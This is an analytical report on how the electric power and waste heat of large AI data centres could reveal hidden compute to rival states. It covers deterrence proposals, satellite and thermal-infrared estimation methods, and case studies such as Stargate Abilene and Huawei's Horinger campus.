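# Electric power and waste heat as signs of hidden AI compute

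## Why a large AI cluster needs power lines and cooling plant

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which draw electricity day and night and turn practically all of it into heat. A big site therefore needs heavy electrical equipment to bring in the power and heavy cooling equipment to remove the heat. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI, concludes that the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project is poor, because a project on this scale is much harder to keep secret.

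Some proposals for restraining an AI race depend on this still being true when a government is trying to hide a cluster.

### The exposed posture and breakout time

One such proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival powers can deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. A state that saw a rival getting close would fear permanent domination and could wreck the project first, through covert sabotage, a cyberattack or a strike on the data centre. Each side expects this of the other, so neither tries. This is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction with nuclear weapons. Because the threat needs targets, the scheme includes openness about data centres and a preference for rural sites, where an attack would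 spare civilians, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains. Such an agreement is an exposed posture, in which AI sites stay visible and open to attack so that neither side can race in secret.

The main complaint in that article is that rivals may see too little of each other's projects for the threat to work. In defence of deterrence, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that frontier data centres are so large, and give off so much heat, that a state cannot easily put them underground out of reach of conventional attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, says each side must be able to see and sabotage dangerous work faster than a rival can turn it into a decisive advantage. It judges that the arrangement carries a high risk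 of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to keep projects vulnerable as well as visible. If they became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and states would have no less drastic option in a crisis.

Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* defines "breakout" as producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the time this would take at 12 months or more for over a decade. Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* distinguishes this from "sneak-out", which means doing the same at secret plants and which American intelligence thought more likely. For AI, breakout time is the time from a decision to stop leaving compute exposed to attack until a useful amount of hardened, hidden or dispersed compute is running. If rivals need longer than that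 to notice and act, their threat to act won't deter the move.

Openly built sites give a rough idea of the shortest possible breakout. According to Epoch AI's primer, xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days, after being told it would take two years, and the site was running 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by September 2024. For xAI's next site, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to February 2025 and the first 239 MW of computers to October. Google's third building at Omaha took about 20 months from foundation to operation. These builders could order equipment under their own names and didn't need to disguise deliveries, so a secret builder would probably take longer.

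The time available for a response may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two powers that pause AI development while their computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheated on the first day, but 5.7 months if it cheated two years into the pause. These figures come from a scenario, not measurements, but the growth of compute alone is enough to shorten the time. The figures count from the start of the cheater's research, so any months it first spends on a hidden site would be added to them.

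A site is hardened if it can survive an attack, hidden if outsiders cannot find it, and dispersed if its parts lie in many places. None of these implies another. A cluster in a mountain tunnel with rows of coolers outside the entrance is hardened, but anyone with a satellite image can find it. A data centre on the seabed, as examined in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), might be well hidden, but an ordinary explosive charge could still wreck it. Twenty unremarkable data centres of 5,000 chips each are dispersed even if all of them are publicly listed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many such sites work as one.

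### From the power line to the cooling tower

To compare hiding places, this report uses a reference cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) that draws 150 MW in total. One H100e is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* uses this unit to add up chips of different makes. The average American home draws 1.2 kW, so 150 MW would supply roughly 120,000 homes.

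*Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) traces the electricity inwards from the grid. A site of more than 100 MW normally sits near a transmission line at 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts, because a higher voltage carries the same power with less current, and the loss in a wire grows with the square of the current. Delivering 150 MW takes about 350 amps at 230 kV and about 2,500 amps at 33 kV, so the same wire would lose about fifty times as much power at the lower voltage. Engineers therefore keep the voltage high until the power is close to the building.

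The power enters a substation on the site. A 150 MW campus could use two 80 megavolt-ampere transformers (for this purpose, a megavolt-ampere is about the same as a megawatt), or three, so that one can fail. Manufacturers generally make these to order and take more than a year to deliver them, which would hinder a quick breakout. From the substation, power at 11 to 33 kV runs to much smaller transformers beside each computer hall, which reduce it to 415 volts. Each of these has a 2 to 3 MW backup generator next to it, usually diesel, with an engine comparable to a locomotive's. Backing up the whole reference cluster would take fifty or more generators. Batteries inside the building cover the minute or so that the generators need to start. Distribution units feed power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.

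Nearly all of the power becomes heat in the racks. One Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall that takes up half a square metre of floor, and its processors use more than 100 kW. A rack in an ordinary data centre uses about 10 kW, and fans and air conditioning can remove that much heat. At ten times that density, operators clamp metal plates onto the chips and pump coolant through the plates. The coolant passes its heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the building.

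Several kinds of equipment can release the heat outdoors. A water-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, moving heat from the building's water into a second loop that runs through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. An air-cooled chiller has no tower and blows outside air across its refrigerant coils instead. A dry cooler blows air over pipes and uses no refrigeration. All this equipment needs a lot of open air, so it stands beside the halls or on their roofs. In September 2025 Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for 200 MW by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate the reference cluster would need 75 to 90. Analysts can estimate a site's power by counting such units in satellite images.

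### The heat balance

The cooling method changes how the heat leaves and has almost no effect on how much of it there is. Energy that enters a site as electricity either leaves it or stays there and warms it up:

rate of energy storage = electric power in − heat out

When the site runs steadily, its temperature stays constant, so the left side is zero and the heat leaving the site equals the electricity entering it. This holds for computing because it does no mechanical work on the outside world, and the light that leaves through optical fibres carries a negligible amount of energy. A chiller only moves heat from one place to another, and the electricity that drives it also turns into heat.

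At full load, the reference cluster sheds 150 MW of heat, whichever cooling method its designers choose. Cooling towers that removed all of it by evaporation would lose about 5,300 tonnes of water a day. Dry coolers that warmed the air by 10°C would have to move some 12,000 cubic metres of air a second. A river or the sea could take the heat instead, with a flow of 3.6 cubic metres of water a second for the same 10°C rise. Engineers can release the heat as water vapour rather than hot air, or spread it over a larger volume so that each part warms less.

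Sites seldom run at full capacity, and they give off less heat when they run below it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put average use at above 80% of capacity for AI training, against 50 to 60% for ordinary cloud computing. Rock or stored water around a site can also absorb heat for a time and release it later, so the heat leaving the site at a given moment may not match the power it is using.

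### Why estimates for 100,000 H100s run from 100 to 200 MW

Published power figures for the same number of chips differ by a factor of two, mostly because they count different equipment. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 MW. NVIDIA lists a maximum of about 10.2 kW for its standard server with eight H100s, or 1.28 kW per chip including processors, fans and power supplies. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, add about 10% for storage, network switches and other equipment, and round the result up to 150 MW. These figures cover only IT power, the draw of the computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. To estimate it, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

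| What the figure counts | kW per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Round number, for orders of magnitude | 1.0 | 100 MW |
| Servers at maximum draw | 1.28 | 128 MW |
| Servers, storage and network | about 1.5 | about 150 MW |
| The whole site, with cooling and losses | 1.8 to 2.1 | 180 to 210 MW |

The figure in the first row comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which uses a round number because only the approximate scale matters there. Patel and Nishball's own estimate of yearly consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours, supports the last row, since it is equivalent to an average of 181 MW.

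The reference cluster's 150 MW is the power for the whole facility. Dividing it by a multiplier of 1.2 leaves 125 MW for the computers, or 1.25 kW per H100e. A cluster of actual H100s would need somewhat more than that, and one of newer chips would need less.

### Newer chips need less

The power needed per H100-equivalent (H100e) is falling quickly at Google's Omaha campus. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that each building has about 79 MW of IT load. The first building, running since April 2024, holds 40,000 H100e. The third, which probably started up in June 2026, holds about 111,000, and Epoch AI projects about 401,000 for the fifth in July 2028. The whole campus now has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, or 1.19 kW each. In 2028 it would have 904,000 on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each, an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. Colossus 2, which uses newer Nvidia chips than the H100, is already at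 0.85 kW per H100e.

More efficient chips make a hidden cluster harder to detect. At 0.44 kW each, 100,000 H100e need 44 MW for the computers and a little over 50 MW for the whole site, about a third of the reference cluster's power draw and heat output. A finding that 150 MW would be detectable at a given kind of site therefore applies to a cluster built with chips of the H100's generation. A state that could build the same capacity in secret with the best chips of 2028 would have much less power and heat to hide.

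The reference cluster's 125 MW is already small beside the largest open sites. Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus first at 1,037 MW of IT power, about eight times as much, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Each estimate has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 1 held the record for a single site when it reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the record has doubled every seven months since.

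A relatively small cluster could still do harm. Patel and Nishball calculate that 100,000 H100s could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in four days. A cluster of about that size is also not small everywhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, or about 78,000 H100e.

### Detection and attribution

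A signature is any measurable effect of a site on its surroundings from which an outsider can infer what goes on inside. A strong signature can be enough for detection, which means noticing that something is there, but not for attribution, which means establishing that it is an AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW whose owners are not hiding them. The reference cluster, at 150 MW, is fifteen times that size, though they do not rule out that a concealed cluster as large could go undetected. Even if an analyst finds a building that draws a constant 150 MW and is surrounded by coolers, it could be a bitcoin mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 crypto mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

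*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to whistleblowers, intelligence work and monitoring devices on the chips. It can remain uncertain who uses a site even when nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI has followed the Omaha campus in satellite images from bare ground to its third working building and has read the draft air permit for its cooling towers, but it still marks its listing of Google DeepMind as the site's user "speculative".

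## Stargate Abilene: estimating power from cooling equipment

Stargate is a $500 billion programme of American data centres for OpenAI, and its first campus is at Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. None of the three has tried to hide the campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists it at 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e, spread evenly over eight buildings. Each building has 103 MW of IT power and draws about 147 MW including cooling and losses, almost exactly as much as the reference cluster.

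### Finding the site and dating it

Epoch AI starts its search from a lead. According to its *Methodology*, leads come from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media posts and the group's own earlier research, which already included Abilene. The lead can be vague. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff searched satellite images of Madison County until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while searching an Ohio business park for one of Meta's buildings.

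Seen from above, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in its combination of cooling equipment outside the walls, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which tests what ordinary satellite photographs can show about such sites, a hall of the same size surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

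For dates, Epoch AI relies heavily on Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites whose pictures are free and frequent. Each pixel covers ten metres of ground. At that size a chiller or a car is invisible, but cleared land, new walls and a finished roof all show up. For the details Epoch AI buys pictures from companies such as Airbus and Vantor, in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. At Abilene it combined both kinds with documents and company statements:

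| Date | Evidence | What Epoch AI concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing for the first two buildings | Construction has begun |
| 28 June 2025 | Chillers in place at Building 1 | Nearly finished |
| 26 September 2025 | Cars in neat rows at Building 1, trucks and machinery still at Building 2 | Building 1 is running |
| 24 March 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete, with fewer cars than at the first two | Not yet fully running |
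| 28 July 2026 | Buildings 5 to 8 have roofs | Operation not confirmed |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle tells investors it has delivered six buildings, or 618 MW | Buildings 5 and 6 are running |
| 1 November 2026 | Pace of the earlier buildings | Buildings 7 and 8 are probably running |

The parked cars in the March entry turned out to be a useful clue. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, counted four buildings and 0.6 GW as operating. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, which fits only two buildings. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists the same report with 0.3 GW, and the group now dates the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. The pictures showed the walls and chillers correctly, but a hall can look finished for two months before its computers are running, and nothing outside has to change when they start.

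Epoch AI extrapolated the last row of the table, with no picture to confirm it. Building 8 in March looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 took about seven more months to start up, so Epoch AI added seven months to the March date. A quarter of the capacity it lists for the campus rests on this reasonable extrapolation.

### From fans to megawatts

According to R&D World, Crusoe cools Abilene's chips by piping chilled liquid over them in a sealed circuit, which takes about a million gallons to fill and then needs only small top-ups. The heat leaves through long rectangular units beside the buildings, not through evaporative cooling towers. Epoch AI identifies the units as air-cooled chillers because an image at 30 cm resolution shows 24 fans on each one, whereas a cooling tower would have a few fans several metres across.

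The number of fans on a chiller helps indicate how much heat it can shed, because air has to carry that heat away. A chiller that sheds 2 MW into air that warms by 10°C has to move nearly 7 cubic metres of air a second through each of its 24 fans. More or larger fans can move more air, so the chiller can shed more heat.

Epoch AI did not derive its model from this physics. It collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted curves that relate the features visible from above (the number of fans, their diameter, the floor area of the unit) to the cooling capacity that manufacturers state. The rest is arithmetic:

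IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's maximum power draw divided by the maximum draw of its computers. It is larger than the cooling overhead because it also includes the electricity that drives the chillers.

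The power estimate for Abilene can also be used to estimate how many chillers each building has. Dividing a building's total power of 147 MW by its IT power of 103 MW gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for most companies outside the biggest cloud firms. The building's chillers must be able to remove between 103 and 147 MW of heat. If each removes about 1.65 MW, as Epoch AI estimates for those at Colossus 2, a building has between 62 and 89 chillers, with about 1,500 to 2,100 fans in total.

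IT power can also be estimated from the number of chips. Crusoe disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the estimated IT power works out to 2.06 kW per chip. Epoch AI assumes that the rest of the servers and the network add 74% to the power of the AI chips themselves. Dividing by 1.74 gives 1.18 kW per chip, close to Nvidia's rated maximum of about 1.2 kW for the version in these racks. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable than the cooling model, but companies seldom publish how many chips they have installed, so it usually has to estimate power by counting fans.

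### How wrong the count can be

Cooling units that look alike from above can differ considerably in capacity. A fan running at half speed moves about half the air, and one customer may want quiet chillers while another wants powerful ones. Specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate from Epoch AI's model. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, from late 2025, quotes an earlier description of the method that attributed this range to fan speed. The current description attributes it more broadly to the operating point the builder chooses.

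In practice the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was nearly exact. For one, a Google building at Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 MW. The permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which comes to 211.7 MW at the industry's usual conversion of 3 gallons a minute per ton of cooling and about 4.4 kW per ton.

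That match applies only to the towers. Epoch AI puts the IT load of each Omaha building at about 79 MW, just over a third of the heat these towers could remove. Spare units or room for growth might explain the gap, but an estimate of IT load based directly on the towers' capacity would have been nearly three times Epoch's figure.

At other sites, Epoch AI had to compare its model with less direct evidence, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those reference values. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data after larger initial errors, so it may be somewhat less accurate at new sites. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way in 80% of cases, an estimate for the reference cluster, which has 125 MW of IT power, would fall between about 90 and 175 MW. An analyst could tell from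 any estimate in that range that the data centre was very large. The error matters more to an inspector who wants to know whether a declared site holds 100,000 or 150,000 H100e.

Misidentifying the type of cooler causes a much larger error in the power estimate than misjudging fan speed. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which shed much less heat than similar-looking cooling towers because no water evaporates in them. The mistake was obvious because 1.5 GW was too much for a building of that size, but an error of 50% might have gone unnoticed.

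Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power at Abilene, some from company reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. In September, Oracle said that six buildings represented 618 MW, which is exactly the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had already reported. This match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both companies were presumably using the same design documents.

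All these figures also describe capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it follows use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because chips sit idle and need maintenance. A daylight photograph of a chiller doesn't show how hard it is working. Satellite temperature measurements can give a better indication.

### Substations, generators and permits

The electrical equipment provides a check that does not depend on fans. A 200 MW substation was built at Abilene in 2022, was expanded in 2024, and could supply the first two buildings. A second substation, rated at 1 GW, looked close to completion in January 2026 and complete by July. Together they can carry 1.2 GW, close to the 1.18 GW that eight buildings at 147 MW each need. The site also has its own gas-fired power plant, so the substations' combined rating is an upper limit on what the campus draws from the grid, not a measurement of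 it.

When analysts cannot read a substation's rating from an image, they sometimes infer it from a neighbouring substation, as the Federation of American Scientists study does at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. The local utility had published an annotated aerial view that labelled one substation 8 MW and a planned one 150 MW. A third, which appeared later, covered about the same area as the second, so the study inferred that it was also rated at 150 MW. The utility's announcement supports this estimate, although it put the second substation's actual supply at 142 MW.

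In the United States, a substation is usually an open grey yard full of steel frames and transformers, and sharp pictures also show the pylons leading to it. In China, substations are often inside rectangular buildings with cables coming out. Builders in the Emirates sometimes put substations indoors too, perhaps because of the heat. The cables between a substation and the data halls may run underground. A substation next to a data centre may also belong to somebody else.

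Backup generators stand in rows along the walls, and analysts can tell them from chillers because they have no fans on top. American builders usually need an air-quality permit for them because diesel engines pollute, and the permit lists the number of engines and the output of each. Their combined output often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest campuses it is increasingly far lower. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. At Abilene, OpenAI gave up an expansion to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft has since joined Crusoe in a 900 MW project on the adjacent land.

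### Users and chips

With that second project, OpenAI and Microsoft will have neighbouring data centres built by the same developer, and it will be impossible to tell them apart by their roofs. Cloud companies rent computing to AI developers under contracts that are often secret, so even a perfect power estimate may not show who uses a site or how much of it they use.

The chips are hidden too, and estimates of computing capacity depend heavily on which type is assumed. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. At Abilene it inferred Blackwell chips, which gives 127,000 H100e per building. The same 103 MW would have run only about 71,000 actual H100s. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on computing and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures are of limited use for tracking computing power because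 the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to extract. The Federation of American Scientists study accepts that cameras cannot see chips, but describes the pictures as useful for checking construction independently and roughly estimating capacity. The Abilene figures support both positions. The power estimate was accurate to within tens of percent, but the estimate of computing capacity depended on a company's disclosure and on sales records. Before the roof goes on, though, a photograph of the foundations can sometimes show how many rows of racks the builder plans.

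### Announcements that pictures contradicted

A site's owner may also give a false impression without hiding anything. The Federation of American Scientists study followed a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, built by Khazna, the largest builder of such sites in the Middle East. Khazna announced the project in October 2024 as 20 halls of 5 MW each. A picture from May already showed two fenced construction yards. The company said it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 picture taken a day earlier confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and a dark strip that was becoming a road.

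On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture from 3 April showed parts of the foundations still missing, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, according to the study. The opening date slipped from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase. The pictures had already made the earlier date look impossible.

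Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where permits covered 15. Epoch AI's estimates of the facility's power ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

In both cases the analysts knew where to look and had a specific statement to test, and pictures work well for this kind of check. If a treaty required states to declare their data centres, inspectors would be in the same position and could check each declaration against the coolers and substations at the site.

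### Horinger: the method in China

Permits, utility announcements and public statements by executives provide information about American sites. Much less of this information was available for Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the campus's computing capacity mainly from commercial satellite images.

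The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour had no visible cooling at all. The South and West zones had many more units. Because AI racks give off much more heat than ordinary ones, Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone probably did not hold powerful AI chips and left it out. They estimated 286 MW of IT power for the four remaining buildings by counting the cooling units.

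They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One picture showed what appeared to be condensed vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had red or blue "ghosts", which appear around moving blades because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments. These signs indicated that three of the four buildings were running in August. A lack of vapour doesn't show that a building is idle, since a cooling tower may give off no visible plume in warm, dry air.

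The step from power to computing capacity was less certain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the cooling-based capacity of 286 MW by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger development area. This gives about 216 MW, of which 170 MW belongs to the three working buildings. Huawei's own halls may be fuller or emptier than the regional average. From Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay for delivery and installation, Cottier and Bye inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

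The choice of chip also affects a site's signature. Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, needs 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e, against 0.81 kW at Abilene. With the same Huawei chips, a reference cluster of 100,000 H100e would need about 210 MW for the computers alone. For now, a Chinese programme that had to rely on domestic chips would have much more heat to hide than an American one of the same computing capacity.

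The exercise is a fair test of how well the method works with fewer documents, but it doesn't test the method on a secret site. Construction began with an official ceremony in October 2023, Huawei's own documents described the type of server on the campus, and a local government notice announced the completion of one building in September 2026.

### What a catalogue of public sites covers

Epoch AI launched its public catalogue in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held 2.5 million H100e, or about 15% of the world's stock. Koopmanschap and Barten still used that share in July 2026, when they wrote that the catalogued sites housed 15% of 20.2 million AI chips. Their total is probably in H100e, since Epoch AI's April report put world sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. The 15% share was already out of date by July, as Liang (2026) reported 27% across more than 60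 sites in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Epoch AI gave 44% across 86 sites in September and 46% (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%) on 3 December.

Most of what is missing from the catalogue is not hidden. Epoch AI mainly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest, and it expects many data centres under 100 MW to add up to a significant amount. The share it covers rose from 15% to 46% in 13 months as it searched more countries and more data centres opened. Neither figure is a detection rate, since a site may be missing only because nobody has added it yet.

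The catalogue is even less informative about deliberate hiding, because each site in it began with a lead that someone was free to publish, such as a press release, a permit, a newspaper story or a post by Elon Musk. A secret programme would try to avoid producing such leads. All the evidence on accuracy comes from sites whose location was already known, so it shows how well analysts can measure a data centre once they are looking at it, but not how likely they are to find one without a lead. A proper test would give analysts a region containing data centres they had not heard of and count how many they missed. The search of Madison County comes closest, but there the analysts knew the county and the company, and already had an example of the building.

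According to the Federation of American Scientists study, analysts probably couldn't find large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic. A government could afford such a search more easily than a research group could. At the study's lowest price for commercial satellite images, about $15 per square kilometre, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million, and major powers have their own satellites. Sorting through the warehouses, factories and chiller yards that the search turned up would be harder than paying for it.

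Some data centres have no obvious fans outside, even though nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard design is one example, and it can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. An analyst who searched only for rows of fans would miss such sites today, though Epoch AI expects these designs to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack.

Chip sales give another upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips as traceable to an owning company. They expect that much of the rest could be traced too, leaving on the order of a million untraced chips, or ten reference clusters. This bound applies to a programme that bought its chips in secret, but not to a state that takes chips from a known company's data centres and moves them, because those chips count among the 15.7 million.

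In that case the exposed site might provide the first warning. Its chillers and substations would still be there, so the power estimate would not change. An analyst would have to notice that the fans had stopped, the vapour had gone or the car park had emptied, and empty halls might show none of these signs if the owner kept the cooling running. Epoch AI lists only five high-resolution pictures of Abilene, the latest from July 2026. An intelligence service would take far more, but even daily pictures of the roof could miss the removal of the computers beneath it.

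## A Texas bitcoin mine from orbit: what thermal infrared shows

A working chiller is warmer than its surroundings, but an ordinary photograph can't show this. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal infrared image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, taken from orbit with pixels 3.5 metres across. SatVu (2025) doesn't name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* indicates that it is the one owned by Riot Platforms, which uses 700 MW, nearly five times as much as the reference cluster.

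Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards appear warm in some parts of the site but not in others. The chillers warm up because they release the computers' heat, and the transformers because they lose a little of the power passing through them as heat. SatVu interprets the warm parts as active and the rest as dormant, which is reasonable because a running section would warm both its chillers and its transformers.

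SatVu also says its images show whether new phases are starting up on schedule and how energy use shifts over time, but that would take a series of pictures, not one. The announcement gives no temperatures, no power estimate and no meter reading against which to check the picture. It calls the activity "near-real-time", but the picture most likely dates from 2023, according to Space.com, because SatVu's satellite HotSat-1 failed that December. SatVu sells such images, so the announcement is partly an advertisement.

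### How a satellite measures temperature

Every surface gives off infrared light, and a warmer surface gives off more. The power it radiates per square metre is

M = ε σ T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴) and ε is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect emitter. Gravel and concrete have an emissivity of about 0.9. Bare polished metal can be below 0.1, and because it mostly reflects the cold sky, it looks colder than it is. An analyst who doesn't know the emissivity will get the temperature wrong. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, puts the error at 2 to 3°C when the emissivity changes by 5%.

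The atmosphere blocks much infrared light but lets through two useful bands, mid-wave (3 to 5 micrometres) and long-wave (8 to 14 micrometres). A surface at 27°C gives off more than a third of its radiation in the long-wave band and only about 1% in the mid-wave band. Mid-wave imaging makes up for this with greater sensitivity to temperature and sharper pictures for the same size of mirror. One degree of warming adds about 4% to the emission at 4 micrometres and 1.6% at 10. From 500 km up, resolving 3.5 metres takes a mirror roughly 0.6 metres wide at 4 micrometres and about 1.4 metres wide at 10. HotSat-1 had a mid-wave camera, while Landsat, the American government's long-running series of survey satellites, measures temperature in the long-wave band.

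Sunlight makes both kinds of picture harder to interpret. By day, a bright roof can reflect about as much mid-wave light from the sun as it emits itself. Sunlight also heats surfaces, and Bernstein estimates that this can add 10 to 15°C to the temperature difference between a large roof and its surroundings, even in the morning. Thermal cameras don't need daylight, so an analyst can avoid both problems by using pictures taken at night.

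Cloud blocks both bands and makes most images unusable. Bernstein found about 200 Landsat-5 images of one site in Ohio from the ten years after 1988. After he discarded those that were cloudy or corrupted, or that he could not preview, 50 remained, or five a year. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of heat in cities, notes that a Landsat satellite passes over the same place every 16 days and records temperature in pixels 100 metres across. A state could therefore start up or empty a site months before the next clear image.

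Few civilian satellites take sharper thermal images. In the Federal Foreign Office's verification volume *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021), German government experts counted only two useful sources, Landsat-8 and ASTER, a Japanese-American instrument with 90-metre pixels. They expected nothing sharper from commercial satellites soon, but SatVu launched a sharper one, HotSat-1, two years later. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a trial in which analysts combined HotSat-1 images with ordinary photographs and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably running. The satellite failed after about half a year in orbit. As of December 2025, SatVu planned to launch its replacement, HotSat-2, in 2026 and was building a third satellite.

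Governments probably have sharper thermal images than companies can sell. Zhang (2000) estimated in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* that American KH-12 spy satellites could reach a thermal resolution of two metres if their infrared cameras used the same optics as their ordinary cameras.

### A 10 MW site in large and small pixels

A 10 MW data centre might have coolers that cover 2,000 square metres and are 15 K (15°C) warmer than the ground around them. A thermal camera records the average over each pixel, and a pixel 100 metres across covers 10,000 square metres. The coolers fill a fifth of that area, so they raise the average by only 3 K. If they are split evenly among four pixels, each pixel warms by less than 1 K. With 3.5-metre pixels, the same coolers cover about 160 pixels, and each one shows the full 15 K.

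A single pixel 3 K too warm could be a sunlit car park. Rows of warm pixels in the shape of cooling units, next to a warm substation, are much harder to explain as anything other than a computing site. Finer resolution therefore helps an analyst identify a heat source as well as detect it, though it still can't distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI cluster.

The camera measures very little of the heat that leaves the site. A perfect emitter gives off 391 watts per square metre at 15°C and 479 at 30°C, so each square metre of cooler radiates an extra 88 watts. Over 2,000 square metres that comes to 0.18 MW, just under 2% of the site's 10 MW. Moving air carries away nearly all of the rest, and the camera barely detects it because dry air is almost transparent in the bands that thermal cameras use.

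Even less of a cooling tower's heat goes into warming the air. Zhang calculates that warming a kilogram of dry air from 20 to 30°C takes 10 kilojoules, while evaporating enough water to keep that air saturated takes another 28. Almost three quarters of the heat therefore leaves as vapour. The visible plume above a tower shows up in thermal images because its droplets radiate across the whole band. Further downwind the droplets evaporate, and the plume disappears from the image although the air is still warm.

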